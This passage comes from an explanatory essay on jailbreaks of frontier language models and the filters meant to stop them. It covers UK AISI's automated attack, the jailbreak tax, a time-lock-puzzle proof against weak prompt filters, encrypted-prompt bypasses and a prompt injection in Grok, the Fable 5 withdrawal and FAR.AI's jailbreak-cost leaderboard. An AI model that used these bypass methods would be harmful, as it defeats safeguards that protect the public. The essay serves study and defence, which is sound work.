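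The evidence on robustness is weaker because the red-teamers found so few jailbreaks. If the final system had been no better than the separate filters, they would have found between three and four on average in 198,000 queries. The chance of finding one or none would have been about 12%, assuming that every query was equally likely to lead to a jailbreak. The questions and rewards also differed somewhat between the tests of the systems.

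Red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks that beat the separate filters, after an average of 27 hours, and one that beat the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. But experts outside the bounty, using automated tools and considerable effort, found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, so the result for the final system may partly reflect who tested it.

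Anthropic also writes that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output. But Bailey and colleagues, and later Derya and Sunar, had already evaded monitors that read activations, which is a reason for caution. They could see the weights of the open models they attacked, though, while Anthropic's customers can't see the weights of its models.

### Watching accounts as well as conversations

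The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests AI models and their safeguards. In February 2026, its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that beat both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input filter for OpenAI's GPT-5. The attack took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's filters, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's.

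The attack was harder to develop than its dollar cost suggests. UK AISI spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help. Anthropic and OpenAI both added countermeasures before the institute published its findings.

UK AISI concluded that better filters might not be enough if they judge each exchange separately, and advised companies to look for suspicious patterns across their traffic. Its own accounts were exempt from bans, but the repeated alarms would probably have got an ordinary account banned long before the attack was finished.

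Repeated alarms from one account are stronger evidence of an attack than a single alarm. If a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of an honest user's queries, that user can expect an average of 0.5 false alarms in 1,000 queries. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is less than one in a billion. A company could therefore investigate accounts with ten alarms in 1,000 queries and rarely bother an honest user.

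In practice the errors are correlated. A toxicologist may set off the same filter every day, so a company needs a way to recognise legitimate specialists. An attacker can also spread queries over many accounts, so UK AISI recommends looking at traffic as a whole. This monitoring can also help against decomposition attacks, but companies must keep and analyse more of their customers' conversations to do it, which reduces privacy.

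### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

Defenders had one other comfort, which was that jailbreaking made a model's answers worse. Nikolić and colleagues had called this loss of quality the jailbreak tax, and Cunningham and colleagues found that it could be large. Two attacks of the kind that had beaten Anthropic's separate filters reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

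Anthropic's safeguards report of May 2025 relied partly on this effect. It argued that even successful jailbreaks could seriously degrade a model's help. A year later, Anthropic's own researchers advised against that assumption. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions from five biology and science tests, so that they could check the answers. They tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would. Their main measure was

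loss = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

so a model that falls from 80% to 60% has lost 25% of its ability on the test.

The average loss was 33.1% (20.4 percentage points of accuracy) for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, and 7.7% (7.1 points) for Claude Opus 4.6 when it reasoned for as long as possible. Part of this gap may come from the extra reasoning, which the researchers found made a substantial difference.

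Ciphers help explain the change. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used one, and a model that can't decode a question can't answer it well. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Other jailbreaks, such as role-play, barely reduced the performance of any model except Haiku. Performance also fell more on questions that needed several steps of reasoning than on those that mostly tested recall.

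These results are more consistent with the earlier ones than they first appear. Nikolić and colleagues had already found that the tax depended on the attack, from almost nothing for many-shot jailbreaking to potentially more than 90% for PAIR and TAP. Zhu and colleagues add that the tax on a given attack tends to fall as models improve, so measuring it on an older model can make a newer one look safer than it is.

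Most of the 28 jailbreaks could not get past Anthropic's current filters, so the averages include many attacks that would fail in practice. The most important exception is UK AISI's automated attack. Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy under this attack, which got between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's latest deployed filter on three protected models. One complicated cipher also got past the filter more than half the time, but the model lost roughly a third of its ability.

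The study covers only Claude models and assumes that losses on harmless questions match those on harmful ones. In an early test on a longer agentic task, the average loss was about 40%. Lost performance may therefore still hinder someone who wants a model to do a whole project, even if it no longer spoils individual answers.

### Can a filter be weaker than the model it protects?

Companies want filters that cost much less to run than the model itself. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that using much less computation for the filter than for the model can leave a gap that no filter design will close. Wei and colleagues had made the same point informally in 2023 with their example of Base64.

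The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that is quick to make but slow to solve. In the best-known version, the solver has to find

x^(2^t) mod N, where N = p × q

which means the remainder after dividing by N. Someone who knows only N has to start with x and square it t times in a row, as far as anyone knows, and cannot speed this up by using more computers. The person who made the puzzle knows the prime numbers p and q and can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). With x = 2, t = 10 and N = 3 × 11 = 33, the solver has to square ten times. The maker works out that 2^10 = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. Real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long.

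The attack in the proof then works as follows:

1. The attacker locks a harmful instruction inside a puzzle, which looks like a string of random digits.
2. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose its words. The attacker has one write a harmless prompt, but supplies the digits of the puzzle in place of the random numbers.
3. The target model recovers the digits from the wording of the prompt, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction.

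A filter that has much less computing time than the model can't solve the puzzle. It also can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one, because its wording is just as natural. This makes the prompt much harder to detect than a GCG suffix or a block of cipher text, which a filter could reject for looking strange.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, that harmless prompts vary enough to hide the digits, and that the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to its internal workings. Most importantly, the target is a model specially built to look for hidden puzzles and obey them. Ball and colleagues accept that such a model is contrived, but point out that cryptographic weaknesses that once looked artificial have later led to real attacks. Their theorem shows that no general method can make a fast prompt filter safe for every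 possible model, but not that any chatbot now in use has this weakness.

They also proved a result about output filters that holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. It applies when harm is difficult to recognise from the answer itself, as with a business plan whose damage appears only when somebody carries it out. It does not apply when a filter can easily recognise harmful answers, as it might with plainly written instructions for a known weapon.

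Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot guarantee safety. Their theorem on prompt filters does not cover the probe in Anthropic's January 2026 system, because the probe reads the protected model's activations and so uses the model's own computation. The probe may still fail to detect what the model has decoded.

A simpler version of the same gap appeared in real products in August 2026. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers at the security company Adversa AI hid instructions in encrypted text. The filters could only read the text, but the models could run a program to decrypt it. In the Gemini case, a user obtained restricted content that the output filter could not read because the model encrypted it before replying. The Grok case was a prompt injection, in which a web page made the assistant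 send a user's private data to an attacker.

The researchers reported the attack to Grok's developer, xAI, in June but got no response. They could not report the Gemini attack through Google's disclosure programme, which excludes jailbreaks. Adversa AI (2026) could still reproduce the attack on Grok on 19 August, but the attack's success rate on Gemini had fallen sharply since June. The reports establish that the gap existed, but they give no figures for success rates, so it is unclear how reliably an attacker could use it.

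These prompts got past the filter because it had no access to the decrypted text, not because they required more computing than it had available, as the puzzles in the theorem do. A company could fix this by checking what the model's programs return as well as what the user types. Adversa AI recommends tracking where the decrypted text came from and restricting the actions a model can take because of it.

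## 2026: a model withdrawn over a jailbreak, and the price of an attack

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest model because of a jailbreak. Officials, the company and outside experts mostly accepted that the technique produced the reported answers, but they disagreed about how much this mattered and had no shared way to measure it. Two measures have since gained attention: how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, and how much it costs to find.

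### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

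Anthropic said that red-teamers had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in 1,000 hours of testing, according to CyberScoop. Soon after the launch, a hacker publicly claimed to have jailbroken the model with a prompt. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that it had found a way past the safeguards. At least five other companies called the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Accounts of Friday, 12 June, conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain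 the threat. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

The controls barred Anthropic from providing either model to foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, as Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) explains. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter.

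### What the jailbreak did

Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. She described the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to fix the code instead. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

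Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work and not to any ability unique to Mythos.

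Moussouris went further and argued that this was not a bypass. Defenders need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, so a developer could not remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

The administration took the finding more seriously. According to We Got This Covered, a senior White House official said that the National Security Agency had verified it. Another official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. Models at or above that level would have to go through the administration so it could prepare the government's own systems. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of dismissing the problem as isolated instead of fixing it or pausing access. In NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour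 Talks That Led White House To Act*, a senior official called the controls "a last resort". Senator Warner questioned whether the decision was motivated by national security or hostility to Anthropic.

The agency's check and Anthropic's comparison are compatible, because the agency examined whether the bypass worked and Anthropic examined whether its results were new. But Anthropic's comparison covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. If these were all known or planted, as Moussouris described, the comparison can't show whether the same request would also have led Fable 5 to vulnerabilities that weaker models miss, which would have been more dangerous.

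As well as intervening with Anthropic, the government restricted access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's filters sort cybersecurity requests by risk. They should block requests that mainly help criminals, such as writing ransomware. They should also block high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as breaking into a client's network to test it, because Anthropic can't yet check who is asking. Ordinary debugging and patching should get through. Low-risk work that usually helps defenders, such as looking for vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, falls between these categories. Anthropic allows many of these requests but deliberately blocks a large fraction as a safety margin. This margin also catches some harmless requests, and Anthropic made it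 wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks as well as mistakes. Suppose a filter scores requests from 0 to 100, and every dangerous request scores at least 70. If the filter blocks everything scoring 70 or more, a disguise that lowers scores by 20 will get many dangerous requests through. If it blocks everything scoring 50 or more, the same disguise gets no dangerous requests through, only those that originally scored between 50 and 69, which were probably harmless. Anthropic says that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June was of this minor kind. But a disguise that lowered scores by 60 would defeat either setting, so a margin helps most against jailbreaks that only partly hide a request's purpose.

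Anthropic worked with the government to train another filter to stop the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says this filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers it misses aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only this one known technique. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

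Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The system passes these requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and notifies the user. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected that coding and debugging are defenders' daily work. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, while attackers can use foreign and open models that the controls do not cover.

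Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, but has since rewritten the biology filter's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that this cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85%. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results benefited most. Fable 5 still doesn't answer questions on virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional biologists can't rely on it. Anthropic says it checked that the new filter still generally catches harmful requests, but gives no figure for how well the filter resists jailbreaks.

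### A scale for severity

Anthropic argued that the dispute had grown partly because companies and governments had no standard for deciding which jailbreaks needed urgent action. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began to draft one. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, which is only informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic proposes to score a jailbreak on four axes:

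- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work can score 0.

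The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. They can then raise the level, for example if no quick fix exists, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor rates the jailbreak CJS-0 without scoring the other axes.

Anthropic's appendix illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in a widely used piece of software, which became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had got a model to find Log4Shell then, and no other tool could have done so, the capability gain would have been substantial and the jailbreak would have had a higher rating. Every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would add no capability beyond existing tools and would be rated CJS-0, even if the technique were public and worked at the first attempt.

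If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the report's findings would also get CJS-0 or close to it. The scale therefore builds in the argument Anthropic had made to the government. This is sensible for judging how much harm one jailbreak adds, but it can miss a weakness that the whole industry shares. If several companies sell models with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one model scores lower because an attacker can already get dangerous help elsewhere.

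### Measuring the attacker's time

Another approach is to measure how hard a jailbreak is to find. Researchers who break every model they test, as UK AISI had done by December 2025, can still compare models by how long each one took to break.

Xander Davies of UK AISI gave some of the institute's figures in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model, using a public attack they already knew, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. The time also varied within a single model, from about 10 minutes for some kinds of harmful request to about five hours for biological misuse. It ranged from roughly 30 minutes to five hours across companies' latest models.

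Davies attributed the progress to companies' investment in filters and special training rather than to more intelligent models. In a public contest that UK AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break. Models' scores on a science test accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. This fits Wei and colleagues' 2023 claim that scale alone would not help.

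Davies called time a rough measure. It depends on who the attacker is and what they already know, as the 10-minute result shows. It can also leave out the work of inventing an attack, which took months for UK AISI's automated attack on filters.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models to measure the cost of an attack in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests, which used the same attacks on each company's model. The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 were basic ways of presenting a harmful request, such as a document with a gap for the model to fill. The others added something to the request, such as a persona, a cipher or a follow-up message.

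These can form more than 100 million combinations. The researchers tested 1,000 random ones and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per subject, and tested it further only if it succeeded on at least half. They called a jailbreak universal if it eventually succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one subject.

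| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Estimated above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Estimated above $14,200 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 in at least one subject, compared with about 6% of the random ones. The expert mostly did better where random search had already succeeded, so skill made the attacks more efficient but did not reveal a different kind of weakness.

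The average costs are simply the money spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker who needs only one jailbreak should expect to pay:

cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried before one works × attempts per combination

Suppose each attempt costs 5 cents and one combination in 50 works. The attacker needs 103 attempts to be confident that a combination is reliable, so fully testing 50 combinations would cost about $0.05 × 50 × 103 = $258. If the attacker tries each combination eight times and continues with only the most promising tenth, the average falls to 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination, and the total cost to about $44. The full formula also gives a higher estimate if the successful combinations are close copies of each other, because the attacker then has fewer separate chances.

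By this method, a universal jailbreak cost $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the subject. The exception was biological weapons, for which random search found no universal jailbreak in any of the four models. The expert had found ten such jailbreaks for the earlier Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5, although the newer model was at least as weak in every other subject. This fits Davies' point that robustness comes from targeted investment.

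The scoring was stricter than in many earlier studies. To count as a jailbreak, a reply had to comply, address the original request and contain at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list. Compared with human labels on 600 replies, the automatic judge counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones, so the true number of jailbreaks may be higher. Human labellers found no successful jailbreaks among 200 replies from earlier Claude and GPT models, so the zeros in the table are less likely to be due to the judge. The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

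### What "held" means

FAR.AI says that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held", and the result shows that they resisted attacks that broke two competitors cheaply. This is evidence that companies can stop this kind of attack with methods already in commercial use. FAR.AI based a minimal standard on the result, under which no known or easily found combination of these techniques should reliably get dangerous help from a model. A model that fails the standard has weaker defences than it needs to have. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) states that a model that passes "is not certified secure".

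The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound on the cost to an attacker who searches these combinations at random, not an estimate of what it would cost to break either model. If 0.3% of the combinations worked, 1,000 random tries would still have about a 5% chance of finding none. The random test can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only a success rate above about 0.3%. As many as 300,000 of the 100 million combinations could still be universal jailbreaks, although the expert's failure to find any makes such a high number less plausible. The same bound applies to Grok and Gemini on biology, so it can't rank the models that withstood the test.

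More importantly, the test was static, because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, including UK AISI's automated attack and GCG, which cost much more to run. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, has said the test is deliberately not the hardest possible, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

Stronger attackers had already succeeded against one of the two models. According to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, by the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 states that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. The jailbreaks worked during long tasks and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI reproduced the specific attacks and added countermeasures. FAR.AI's later result is compatible with these findings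 because its attacks were fixed in advance.

A price of $14,200 might deter a curious individual but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. An attacker who can't jailbreak the best-defended model can try others, so a company's safeguards protect the public less if a similarly capable model is cheap to jailbreak.

### Who hears about a jailbreak

Companies can patch only the jailbreaks they know about, and outside researchers say reporting them is difficult. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe three obstacles. Many companies have no official channel for reporting jailbreaks. Those that have one usually require a confidentiality agreement, which can stop researchers from telling governments or other affected companies. And each company grades the severity of reports about its own products, often by unpublished rules.

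Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their security reporting programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to such weapons, but they pay only researchers whom they have accepted and who agree to keep their findings secret. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a working jailbreak before the company has fixed it could help criminals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that these agreements have no time limit and cover even jailbreaks the company has already fixed.

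After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic opened a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model. It doesn't pay for reports, but anyone can submit one without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar channels for other dangers and, eventually, an independent body to receive and grade reports and pass them to every affected company. Software security has had such a body since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have an interest in the outcome, since both find jailbreaks and FAR.AI tests models for developers, but the differences between the companies' programmes are on the public record.

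A reporting channel also has to lead to a lasting fix. On 5 December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relayed a complaint from a researcher who had described seven jailbreaks in July, two of which worked on Claude. The researcher says that Anthropic marked both as resolved, that one later worked again with the same prompts, and that the company did not answer further reports. This is one person's account, and it doesn't establish how often the jailbreak works. If it is accurate, Anthropic failed to block prompts it already had, which it could have done without understanding why they work.

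### A release that waits for the filters

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are again a guarded and a less guarded version of the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2, and professionals at those Anthropic accepts can avoid the safeguards' false positives.

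In August, Anthropic explained that it had launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had now paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.
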